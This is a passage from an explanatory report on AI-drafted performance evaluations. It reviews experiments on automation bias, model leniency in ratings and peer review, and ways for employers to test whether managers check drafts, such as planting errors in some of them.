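| Bankers, no model | 109.1 | Not applicable |
| Bankers, fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Bankers, generic model | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| HR, no model | 59.1 | Not applicable |
| HR, fair model | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| HR, generic model | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Professionals without a model did no better than random selection, and having a model did not help. The possible gains from following the models' advice are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants. Still, the professionals had a financial reason to follow the advice and mostly did not.

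The professionals ignored much of the advice, but its bias still affected their choices. Those who used the generic model chose Italians less often than those who worked alone. The effect on gender is less clear. The conference paper reports that the generic model turned a preference for women into discrimination against them, while the detailed analysis in the full report describes a weaker preference for women. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as strongly with a model as without one. An employer that counted overrides would have considered these professionals very independent, despite both sources of bias.

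### What might explain the difference

The applicants in Wilson's experiment were deliberately alike, so participants had little reason to prefer any of them and lost nothing by taking the advice. In the European experiment, the applicants in a pair could differ in age, education, income and interview score. The professionals had also stated which of these traits they valued before they saw any grades, so they had their own criteria to compare with the model's assessment.

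The participants differed too. Wilson's came from an online panel and earned a flat $8.65, and many had little or no experience of hiring. These differences don't show that professionals are better at resisting advice, because hiring experience made no detectable difference in Wilson's data, and the European professionals' resistance did not improve their choices. Pay doesn't explain the gap well either, since the participants with money at stake would have earned more by following the model.

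The warning about discrimination may have put some professionals off the generic model, but it cannot explain why they were equally unlikely to follow the fair one. The form of the advice may also matter. Wilson's participants saw the system recommend particular people, while the professionals saw a grid of plus and minus signs, which is easier to dispute. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

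The same manager could override some drafts and rely on others. Managers usually have firm views about the best and worst people on their team and may override a draft that contradicts those views. They may know much less about the people in the middle, and there the draft could act as a tie-breaker, as the recommendations did for Wilson's participants. We can therefore learn little from a manager's rewrite of a star performer's draft about how drafts affected the manager's judgement of everyone else.

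In both experiments, people did not adjust their reliance to the quality of the advice. Wilson's participants followed bias in either direction, and the European professionals gave a discriminatory model the same modest weight as a fair one. The professionals also rated the two models as equally fair, although the researchers had explained the difference. How much they said they relied on a model was not significantly related to how often they followed it, so an employer that surveys managers about whether drafts influence them would probably learn very little.

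### Opinions in a writing assistant

Drafted prose is harder to reject outright than a recommendation, because a manager who dislikes one sentence will usually edit it and keep the rest.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether a writing tool that favours one opinion influences the people who use it. They asked 1,506 participants to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a language-model assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. All participants then completed a survey of their own attitudes to social media, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts.

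The assistant affected the opinions participants expressed in their posts and also their answers in the survey, which they completed without its help. The survey result matters more for evaluations. A manager could sign a slightly harsh paragraph and still think well of the engineer, but if the manager's opinion changes too, it can affect the rating, the calibration meeting and next year's assignments. JPMorgan's rule that managers must choose the score themselves would not prevent this.

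The effect on managers could be smaller, because a manager has seen the engineer work for a year, whereas many people have only a loose opinion about social media and society. It could also be larger, because a manager often receives a complete argument about one person, with dates and examples, before writing anything. Jakesch and colleagues did not test either situation.

A draft's influence on the reviewer can be helpful. In the machine learning course described earlier, drafts occasionally led assistants to notice errors they had missed when grading. A draft that reminds a manager of good work from February also changes the manager's judgement, to the worker's benefit. But a manager reading a draft has no easy way to tell a useful reminder from a slanted account.

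### Recruiters who felt in control

A model can also influence a verdict earlier, by supplying the standards and summaries a person uses to reach it. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States who recruit staff using generative AI. Nearly all considered themselves in charge. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" Another said that his organisation did not use AI to make any real hiring decisions.

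The same man described using Google's Gemini to transcribe conversations with hiring managers, pick out themes, and write the interview questions and scoring rubrics, and said his team didn't have to do much to the results. A third recruiter asked an AI tool to summarise each candidate's answers and passed the summary to the hiring manager. The full transcript was available, but "it's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them". A fourth "almost blindly" advanced the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved, yet still felt in control because she had given the agent its instructions and was responsible for the outcome.

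Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" in this kind of work. The phrase fits the arrangement they found, but they cannot tell how many hiring decisions AI changed, because they had no comparison group of recruiters working without it. They also approached 560 people to find most of their participants, and recruited only people who already used the tools. One interviewee thought the influence had been good. She had been reluctant to hire an applicant whom a colleague knew, but changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who then did well on a take-home assessment.

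Drafted evaluations can work in much the same way. Suppose a company has never assessed support engineers on "ownership", but the model's draft includes the word because it is common in the training text. A manager who reads "lacks ownership" and asks whether it is fair may be conscientious, but is now judging the engineer by a standard that the model introduced. Without the draft, the manager might have asked whether customers' problems stayed fixed, and might have rated the engineer highly.

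The choice of examples has a similar effect. A draft that devotes three paragraphs to deadlines and half a sentence to helping new colleagues implies that deadlines are a much more important part of the job. The manager can verify every example without noticing this emphasis. A company can reduce the problem by writing its own criteria, although the model would still determine how much space each one gets.

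### How generously models rate people

Drafts could push evaluations to be too harsh or too kind. The support engineer's draft was too harsh, but research on model-written ratings suggests that drafts could often be too kind.

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500. On an ordinary five-point scale, the model gave about 60% of them the middle score, "meets expectations", and almost never used the lowest. Rilke and Sliwka then told it to compare each chief executive with the others, reserving the lowest score for the worst 20% and the second-lowest for the next 20%. It gave the lowest score to 0.2%, about one person, and the second-lowest to 3.4%. Presenting the chief executives in groups of five raised the share with the lowest score to only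 0.8%.

Like the models, human managers in the company data that Rilke and Sliwka reviewed rarely used the bottom scores and gave many more high ratings than low ones. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learned this pattern from text that people wrote. A draft may therefore be no more lenient than the review a manager would have written alone, but it is unlikely to make an overly lenient manager stricter.

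The leniency depended heavily on the evidence. In a second test, Rilke and Sliwka had the model write job applications at five quality levels and then rate them without being told their levels. Its ratings were again too high on the ordinary scale. But when it rated five applications at once and was given a target distribution, it gave each score to roughly a fifth of the applications.

The third test used data from an earlier experiment in which online workers typed out text from blurred images. Supervisors saw each worker's results on one page out of ten, along with the average and spread for all workers, and estimated the worker's overall score out of 100. Their ratings were almost 10 points more generous when they knew the rating would determine a bonus. The model's ratings, based on the same information, were not more generous when a bonus was at stake. They were also closer than the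 supervisors' ratings to the workers' true scores, by about 9 points when there was no bonus and 13 when there was.

A tool that counts resolved tickets and has the team's average resembles the third test. A tool that drafts from a manager's remark that someone "had a decent year" is much closer to the first. This also helps explain the support engineer's case, where the project tracker gave the model a definite number of missed deadlines on which to base a harsh evaluation. A model that follows figures closely will do so even when they are wrong.

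### Scores in academic peer review

Academic peer review is more like a performance review than shortlisting is, because the reviewer writes several paragraphs about someone's work and scores it. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied reviews from three large machine learning conferences. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each review a language model had written, and counted a review as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%.

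At one conference, 10,945 papers received at least one AI-assisted review and at least one ordinary review. The AI-assisted reviews scored the same papers higher, by an average of 0.24 points on a ten-point scale for papers with little AI-written text and 0.34 points for papers with more. The gap was 0.4 to 0.5 points for papers that another human reviewer had rated poorly, but there was no gap for papers rated well.

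*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites a separate analysis of the same conference that found a smaller difference of about 0.14 points and a 3.1% increase in a paper's chance of acceptance. In Zhu and colleagues' own test, GPT-5-mini overrated papers that human reviewers had scored low, even though it was told to pay close attention to weaknesses and given sample papers showing what each score meant. Telling a drafting tool to "be critical" may therefore not stop it from overrating weak work.

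Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. People who use AI may already be more lenient or less sure of the subject. Sharma and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o write complete reviews without human involvement. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. At the same conference, it scored papers with little AI-written text 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did, far more than the 0.24-point increase for people who used AI.

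The small gap could mean that reviewers removed most of the model's leniency, which would be encouraging for employers that rely on managers to correct drafts. Or most reviewers may have used the model only to polish their own text, in which case the gap is weak evidence about people who start from a finished draft. Word frequencies can't distinguish between these two uses.

AI can make evaluations harsher as well as more lenient. Senior researchers called area chairs read all the reviews of a paper, then write a meta-review that summarises them and gives a decision. Among papers with similar scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when area chairs used AI. But when GPT-4o wrote the meta-reviews alone, it accepted 44 of 230 papers, while the area chairs had accepted 107. An employer can't assume that its tool is lenient because other tools are, or that a tool that writes favourable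 reviews will also write favourable promotion recommendations.

### The same work in different words

A draft can also favour some workers without giving anyone a better score. Suppose a man and a woman ran a project together. The draft about the man credits him with "driving the project", and the draft about the woman praises her for "supporting the team throughout". Both statements could be true and both workers could receive a 4, but a promotion committee looking for leaders would see only the man as one.

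The rating and peer review studies above did not compare how models describe men and women, and average scores would not show the difference. The line manager may miss it too, because each draft reads well on its own and the difference is visible only when the two are side by side. An employer could look for it by giving the tool the same notes many times under a man's name and a woman's name and comparing the drafts.

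The hiring experiments suggest that managers would not reliably remove the pattern. Wilson's participants reproduced a preference for one racial group almost exactly, and even professionals who rejected much of the generic model's advice still showed some of its preference for Germans. But those systems gave recommendations and grades, and a few slanted verbs could well have a weaker effect.

### How undeserved praise can hurt workers

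Generous drafts put strong workers at a disadvantage if the tool inflates ratings for weak performance but not for strong performance, as in peer review. If a company divides a fixed bonus pool according to ratings, a worker who moves from a 2 to a 3 gets a larger share, and people whose ratings stayed the same get less.

The effect can be more serious in a layoff. An employer that has to cut ten jobs may check past reviews and find nearly everyone rated "meets expectations" in similar, fluent paragraphs. It then has to choose on some other basis, perhaps salary, attendance or whom the director knows. An accurate record of good work would have been the support engineer's best protection, because the medical leave could count heavily against the engineer if the employer chose by attendance.

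Weak performers can suffer too. Suppose a manager worries about a technician's careless fault reports but signs the drafted evaluation three years in a row, because each draft is kind and contains nothing false. A new manager then reads the fault reports and starts a performance improvement plan with a 60-day deadline. The technician had three years to improve but did not know it was necessary.

If the company dismisses the technician, the old reviews may help the technician's case at a tribunal. The tribunal could reasonably ask why the employer praised the work for three years and then found it unacceptable within two months. The employer would have to argue that its own signed reviews were wrong, and the first manager might have to admit having had doubts all along. But an honest paragraph in the first year might have saved the technician's job, whereas a successful claim may bring only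 money.

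## What makes reviewers more independent of the draft

Managers may miss errors in drafts because people are bad at checking machines' output, or because employers give them finished text, a queue of drafts to review and very little time. Green leans towards the first explanation, while the regulators' conditions are based on the second. If the regulators are right, an employer can improve review by changing the order of the work, what the manager sees, or what the manager is accountable for. Researchers have tested several of these changes, though mostly outside performance management.

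### Judging the worker before reading the draft

The simplest change is to have the manager record a rating, a recommendation and a few reasons before the tool shows a draft. A manager who has already written "reliable, with one slip in March" anchors on their own judgement instead of the draft's. This record also makes any disagreement with the draft obvious, so the manager has to decide which version is right.

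Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of this idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified that ingredient about a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make them think first. They made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

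| | No AI | AI with immediate explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI misled them. They did not improve results overall, presumably because people also rejected some good suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited most, so a manager who dislikes writing reviews may gain less from the extra step.

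A newer trial with a language model found no overall advantage in answering before consulting the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted the model from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who started with the model did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took about a minute longer per case.

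The model alone scored 87% in this trial, while doctors without it scored 75%. When a tool is that much better than its users, being influenced by it early does little harm. An employer without such evidence about its drafting tool can't assume the same. Everett and colleagues also did not plant errors in the model's answers, whereas Buçinca and colleagues found a benefit specifically when the AI was wrong.

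Reading the records before the draft may help too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries of Amazon reviews along with some customer reviews. The summaries moved people's opinions of a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read them first, and by 0.4 points when they read the customer reviews first. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones, especially when they came first. The customer reviews had about the same influence in either position, which suggests that a manager who reads a harsh draft first can still correct that impression by reading the records. But the participants had to read both, whereas a busy manager could read only the draft.

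Something similar happens when people use a model to come up with ideas. In *Timing Matters* (2025), participants who consulted a language model before thinking alone ended up with ideas closer to the model's than participants who thought first did, and felt less ownership of the result.

Having managers answer questions after they read the draft looks less promising. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. After a first reading, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, about what would happen if a step changed, or both. Those who considered the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but not significantly fewer than people who answered no questions.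 In an analysis that adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate feedback. Participants rated the combination of both sets of questions as the most helpful, so managers' approval of a checklist would be weak evidence that it works.

A tool can also present the case against its own conclusion. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered test questions with help from a language model. When users with high trust in the model also received counter-arguments, their over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. A drafting tool could put the best case for promoting the support engineer next to its recommendation against promotion, though the manager would have more to read.

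Deciding before reading the draft preserves the manager's opinion, whether or not it is a good one. The research on ratings suggests that many managers' opinions are quite idiosyncratic, and some managers may defend their first note out of stubbornness. Even so, the course assistants who graded before seeing a draft sometimes found an error they had missed when they read it. A manager who decides first can still learn from the draft, and comparing the note with the signed text would show what changed.

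### A model that comments on the manager's review

The manager can also write the review and have the model comment on it afterwards. The model then cannot anchor the manager's first judgement.

The largest test took place at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 peer reviews to receive AI feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted one of these reviews, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticism, unprofessional remarks and questions already answered in the paper. The system then sent suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore.

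Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group, which received none. Those who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues chose those pairs from reviews that had incorporated most of the suggestions, so the figure describes the better cases. Across all reviews, reviewers adopted 17.7% of the suggestions.

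The feedback had no significant effect on average score changes or on the share of papers accepted. This is reassuring for anyone worried that a model will take over the verdict, but it also makes the trial weak evidence that feedback corrects wrong verdicts. The system rarely pointed out factual misunderstandings, because it could do so only when the mistake was certain and it could quote the passage in the paper that proved it. The trial is much better evidence that a model can make a human review more specific.

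In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received AI feedback on their reviews. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement. A manager might likewise accept the comment "give an example of the lack of ownership" but ignore "does one late delivery justify refusing a promotion?"

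The model should not see the manager's rating before it comments, because it may repeat that judgment and the manager could easily mistake the repetition for a second opinion. Thakkar and colleagues withheld reviewers' scores from their model. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier scores influenced models that graded text. Where the researchers tested an explicit warning, it did not reduce the effect. In the diagnostic trial, Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but its list of diagnoses still included all three of the doctor's in 48% of the cases where it had seen them, compared with 3% where it had not.

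The ICLR feedback took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review, so feedback on twelve reviews would cost an employer around $6. The larger drawback is that the manager has to write the whole review, which takes back most of the time that a drafting tool saves. In return, the employer gets an evaluation that a person wrote, and the European Commission's draft guidelines allow for tools that check a finished human evaluation.

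### Sentences linked to their sources

Dellarocas would have AI gather evidence about a worker instead of writing prose. A manager would ask it to find the memo in which someone corrected a flawed assumption, rather than to describe that person's "strategic thinking." Every item would link to the original document, and the AI would never produce a rating. The worker would see the items first and choose which ones to include.

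In the support engineer's case, requiring a source for every sentence would make the unsupported inference easier to spot, because "lacks ownership" has no obvious source. The tool could link it to the one late delivery, but the manager would see how little evidence that was. Links would help less with the false fact, because "missed three deadlines" would link to the project tracker, which has the original dates. The engineer could correct the mistake by adding the client's emails.

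Given this choice, few workers will volunteer their failures, so the manager would have to be free to add evidence, and the worker free to respond to it. Dellarocas also suggests analysing email threads and meeting transcripts to find people who influence decisions or help colleagues. That could uncover good work that no metric captures, but it is hard to do without the surveillance Dellarocas also warns against.

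Dellarocas proposes the idea but does not report a trial. The nearest experimental evidence is encouraging. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers, whereas explanations could make people rely on the model more. But sources help only if people read them, and Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that people who saw an AI summary in their search results were less likely to click on links. Managers have more at stake than someone searching the web and may behave differently. None of these studies measured how often managers open the links in a drafted evaluation, but an employer could check this in its own logs.

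A tool could also show the evidence before the conclusion, so that the manager sees the client's emails before the paragraph about deadlines. This fits the results on product reviews better than putting links at the end of finished sentences, but it takes longer.

### Accountability and training

Citi and JPMorgan already hold managers responsible for the final text. Whether this makes managers check more carefully depends on what they expect to be held accountable for. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who had to account for their accuracy or their overall performance. In a thesis that cites this work, Wilkins notes that surprisingly little research has examined accountability when people work with automation.

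In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Still, the findings suggest that a sentence about responsibility in a company policy will have little effect on experienced managers who already think they are responsible.

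Paying people for accuracy can make them more careful with AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which participants received AI advice that was usually wrong. Payment for accuracy made them ask for and follow the advice less often, and their answers improved. But they still admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI. A manager who joined the team in November, for example, should write "I can't judge the first ten months", but a form that requires a rating makes that harder, and so does a tool that supplies a plausible one.

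Employers would struggle to pay managers for accurate reviews, because nobody knows the right answer for most judgements. They could still hold managers accountable for the parts that can be checked, for example by asking them to explain a few randomly chosen sentences from their signed reviews. These should include sentences the manager accepted as well as ones they changed. Otherwise the employer would repeat the mistake of the Polish employment offices, where advisers had to justify departing from the algorithm but not following it.

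Training is inexpensive but had limited effect in the second cockpit experiment. Explaining automation bias reduced only commission errors, and reminders to verify had no effect. Warnings did not work well in Skitka's first experiment either. Of the students who knew that their aid could be wrong, only one avoided all six commission errors, and 23% made all six.

So employers should probably explain automation bias to managers but not expect the explanation to help managers remember the engineer's medical leave. They should be more cautious about bias tests, since there is only tentative evidence that the one Wilson and colleagues used before shortlisting had an effect.

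### When the tool gets better

Improving the drafts could make managers less careful. In a 2022 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications with AI recommendations of differing quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on the applications, followed its recommendations more often and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI. The recruiters with the worse AI seem to have stayed alert because they could rely less on its recommendations.

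The recruiters with the better tool did worse overall, which is more worrying than a falling detection rate alone. But they were judging strangers from their applications. A manager who has worked with someone all year has more independent knowledge, so the effect on drafted evaluations could be smaller.

An employer can keep managers alert by having them decide on their own evaluation before they see the draft. It can also plant errors in drafts and remove them before they reach anyone else, which lets it measure whether the other remedies work. Giving managers a worse tool on purpose would be perverse, since some of the extra errors would end up in workers' files.

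### A time budget for twelve reviews

All of these remedies take time, and employers usually buy drafting tools to save it. BCG's reported savings of 25 minutes per feedback form and 80 minutes per longer review roughly indicate how much time is available for them. If both savings are 40% of the original time, the figure Dellarocas cites for BCG's assistant, a form took 62.5 minutes without AI and a longer review took 200 minutes.

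The table applies these figures to a manager with twelve direct reports, assuming 10 minutes to record a judgement before seeing each draft and 15 minutes to read and edit it.

| | Short form | Longer review |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve reviews without AI | 12.5 hours | 40 hours |
| Twelve reviews after a 40% saving | 7.5 hours | 24 hours |
| Time per review after the saving | 37.5 minutes | 120 minutes |
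| Left to read each evidence record | 12.5 minutes | 95 minutes |

The longer review gives the manager time to read the main records and talk to the worker. In the 12.5 minutes allowed by the short form, the manager might get through the project tracker and a page of notes. If finding out what happened to the support engineer's three deadlines takes 20 minutes, the manager runs out of time before considering anything else.

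The employer could let the manager spend some of the saved time reading the records. At 20 minutes per record, the tool would still save 17.5 minutes per short form, or 3.5 hours across twelve. If each record took more than 37.5 minutes to read, the tool would save no time. These estimates assume BCG's figures cover the whole job. If they cover only the writing, managers may already have been reading the records as well, and would have more time than the table suggests.

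A tool bought to save time can therefore leave time for a real review, but only if the employer first sets aside time for checking and counts only the remainder as savings. An employer that promises its finance department the full 40% leaves its managers without the time they need to review the drafts.

### The support engineer's review, rearranged

An employer that wanted to use the best-supported remedies could organise the engineer's review like this:

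1. The engineer lists the year's main work and adds any records that the tool cannot reach, such as the client's emails.
2. The manager reads the list and the main records, and answers two standard questions: did anything outside the worker's control affect the results, and was the worker available all year?
3. The manager records a rating, a recommendation and the reasons for both.
4. The tool drafts a factual account with a link for every sentence. It does not see the manager's judgement or produce one of its own.
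5. The manager corrects the account and adds the evaluation in their own words.
6. A model comments on the finished text, without seeing the rating, and asks for evidence wherever a claim is vague.

The evidence is strongest for having reviewers decide before they read the draft and for using a model to make a human's review more specific. The standard questions in the second step are a reasonable guess, and no experiment tested all six steps together. The process would fit within the time allowed for a longer review, but probably not for a short form.

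The manager would probably catch the error about the three missed deadlines. The engineer has every reason to supply the client's emails, and the manager would read them before seeing a polished account based on the tracker. If the engineer forgot the emails and the manager had not dealt with the client, the manager could still miss the error, because the link would lead to the same misleading dates.

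The tool no longer writes evaluations, so it would be unlikely to introduce the phrase "lacks ownership" into the review. The manager could still write it unprompted. The tool would then prompt the manager for an example, and the manager could provide one, remove the phrase or ignore the comment. At ICLR, reviewers ignored most of the suggestions they received.

The draft's failure to account for the medical leave is the error most likely to get through, because no link can lead to a record the tool can't access. A manager who arranged cover for the engineer should remember the leave when asked about availability, and can then adjust expectations without mentioning the illness. But a manager who joined in November may not know about the leave, and the engineer may prefer not to bring it up. The promotion committee would then compare the engineer's shortened year with everyone else's full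 one.

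## How an employer or regulator could verify the review

Suppose the support engineer's manager truthfully says that they read the records, thought about the year and then signed. The engineer, the HR department and a regulator cannot observe that thinking. They have only the signed text and whatever the software logged, such as who approved the draft, how long it was open, how much of it changed, and how often each manager rejects the tool's proposals. This data is easy to collect, but all of it can look acceptable even when the manager checked nothing.

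### Signatures, minutes and edits

A sign-off record proves that someone using the manager's account pressed a button at a certain time. If the employer adds a box reading "I have checked this against the evidence", the record also proves that someone ticked it. The director in *Ward* did sign the dismissal letter that HR sent him. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists audit trails among the ways to verify human oversight, along with an assessment of whether operators can supervise the system and intervene. An employer could pass both checks even if its managers never intervene.

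Time on page is slightly better evidence, but only when the time is very short. Twelve drafts of 600 words take about half an hour to read at an ordinary speed, so a manager who approved all twelve in six minutes cannot have read them. Longer times are ambiguous. A manager who opens a draft and goes to lunch appears to have spent an hour on it, while one who knows the engineer well may need only four minutes. Once managers learn that HR checks these times, they can leave the window open.

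The amount of editing is a similarly weak measure of review. Some of Biro's physicians edited a draft and left the dangerous fault in it. The most valuable edit to the engineer's review would change "three" to "one", which would barely affect a count of altered words. A manager who wants to look thorough can raise that count by asking a chatbot to rephrase the whole draft.

### Two managers with the same override rate

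The override rate, the share of drafts that reviewers change or reject, seems closer to what regulators care about, since they do not count routine approval as meaningful review. If a manager has changed nothing in hundreds of drafts, the employer should find out why. But a rate above zero does little to show whether the changes were right.

Suppose two managers each review the same 400 drafts, far more than a real line manager would, and 20 of the drafts are faulty. Each manager changes 20 drafts, and any change to a faulty draft corrects it. The first manager changes all 20 faulty drafts, while the second picks 20 at random and corrects one on average.

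| | Careful manager | Random manager |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts changed, out of 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Sound drafts changed, out of 380 | 0 | 19 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 5% |

HR could not tell the two managers apart without knowing which 20 drafts were faulty, and if it knew that, it could have corrected the drafts itself.

The override rate also depends on the tool. If a better model produced only four faulty drafts instead of 20, the careful manager's override rate would fall from 5% to 1%, and HR might suspect carelessness. The manager who changes drafts at random could keep changing 20 and look conscientious. Setting a target rate would make this worse, because a manager required to change one draft in twenty could meet the target with trivial wording changes. In the European hiring experiment, professionals rejected nearly half of the advice and still chose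 no better than chance.

### Separating skill from willingness to object

Psychologists have a standard way of describing the difference between the two managers. Signal detection theory deals with people who must pick out a signal from background noise, such as a radar operator looking for an aircraft. For a manager reading drafts, the signal is a fault, and each draft has one of four outcomes:

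- a *hit*, when the manager corrects a faulty draft;
- a *miss*, when the manager leaves a faulty draft uncorrected;
- a *false alarm*, when the manager changes the substance of a sound draft;
- a *correct rejection*, when the manager leaves a sound draft alone.

The hit rate, or detection rate, is the share of faulty drafts that the manager corrects. The false alarm rate is the share of sound drafts that the manager changes.

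The theory assumes that every draft gives the manager some feeling that something is wrong. Faulty drafts produce a stronger feeling on average, but not always, because some faults look plausible and some true statements look odd. The manager sets a threshold and changes every draft that produces a feeling stronger than it. A nervous manager sets the threshold low and catches more faults, but also changes more sound drafts.

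If the feelings in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the centres of the curves measures how well the manager can tell faulty drafts from sound ones, wherever the threshold lies. This distance is called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1. By symmetry, z(16%) is about −1. A manager who corrects 84% of faulty drafts and changes 16% of sound ones therefore has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

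A manager who corrects 30% of faulty drafts and changes 5% of sound ones has a d′ of −0.52 − (−1.64), or about 1.1. A colleague who corrects 60% of faulty drafts but changes 19% of sound ones has a d′ of 0.25 − (−0.88), also about 1.1. The colleague is no better at recognising faults, and corrects twice as many faulty drafts only because they are quicker to object. The random manager has a d′ of zero because both rates are 5%. The careful manager's rates of 100% and 0% would make d′ infinite, so analysts usually adjust such rates slightly before calculating, which here gives about 5.

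An employer may still prefer the colleague, because missing a false sentence can deny a worker a promotion, while changing a sound one may waste only a few minutes. But some changes to sound sentences also harm people, for example when a reviewer deletes an accurate criticism and a bonus goes to the wrong person.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair output from the AI they oversee. They define oversight as effective when it reliably reduces the risks of using the system, a much harder test to pass than having a person present. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments that used the theory to measure how well people validated information an AI had extracted, a task much like checking a draft's deadlines against the project tracker.

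A low d′ is not necessarily the manager's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that poorly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training can all stop people from noticing the relevant cues. If the manager has to go through three systems to get from the draft to the client's emails, the score reflects the employer's software as much as the manager's ability.

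### Planting errors in drafts

To calculate a hit rate, someone has to know which drafts are faulty. An employer can arrange this by planting known faults, called seeded errors. A test could work like this:

1. A small team outside the managers' reporting line picks drafts at random, perhaps one in ten.
2. The team checks each of these drafts against the evidence record, corrects any real faults and saves the clean version.
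3. It plants one fault of a kind the tool really makes, such as a wrong date or a missing project, and writes down what would count as catching it.
4. The software blocks the seeded draft from reaching the HR system, the worker or any committee.
5. The manager reviews the draft as usual and approves it.
6. The software reveals the fault, whether or not the manager caught it, and restores the clean text for the manager to review again and sign.
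7. The team records a hit or a miss and deletes the seeded version.

The third step matters because a manager can respond to a fault without correcting it. If the seeded fault is a false claim that a technician skipped a training course, changing "skipped" to "did not prioritise" should count as a miss.

The team also needs a false alarm rate, because otherwise a manager could score well by rewriting everything. It can estimate this rate by checking a sample of drafts without planted errors and counting how many correct statements managers changed or removed, ignoring changes of style.

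No seed may reach a worker's file. The block in the fourth step has to hold even if the manager is off sick and HR releases all outstanding reviews on the deadline. The drafting tool must not be able to search the seeded version, or the false sentence could turn up in next year's draft.

Deleting a planted statement does not remove it from the manager's memory. In the writing-assistant experiment, a slanted tool changed what people thought as well as what they wrote. A planted "lacks ownership" could lower a manager's opinion of someone even after the software has revealed the test. Errors planted in live reviews should therefore concern facts the manager can check and dismiss, such as dates and completed projects. An employer that wants to test reactions to unsupported judgements of character should use invented workers, although the manager then can't draw on knowledge of a real person.

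Managers should know that tests take place, but not which drafts are tests. Secret testing would damage trust once somebody noticed a strange error and asked about it. Announcing the tests may make managers more careful, and the measured rate would then describe review under testing. This isn't a problem if the employer keeps testing, but a one-off test could make review look better than it usually is.

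### What airports learned from projected threats

Airport security has used this method for decades. In 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing software called Threat Image Projection (Route Fifty, *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, 2000). The software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reacts. Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice at finding them and no feedback.

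*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software targeted 2.9% of bags. Screeners knew they were being monitored and pressed a button when they suspected a threat. If the threat was fictional, the software told them immediately, and they had to inspect the same bag again without it. Managers should likewise review the draft again with the planted fault removed, because it may still contain a real one.

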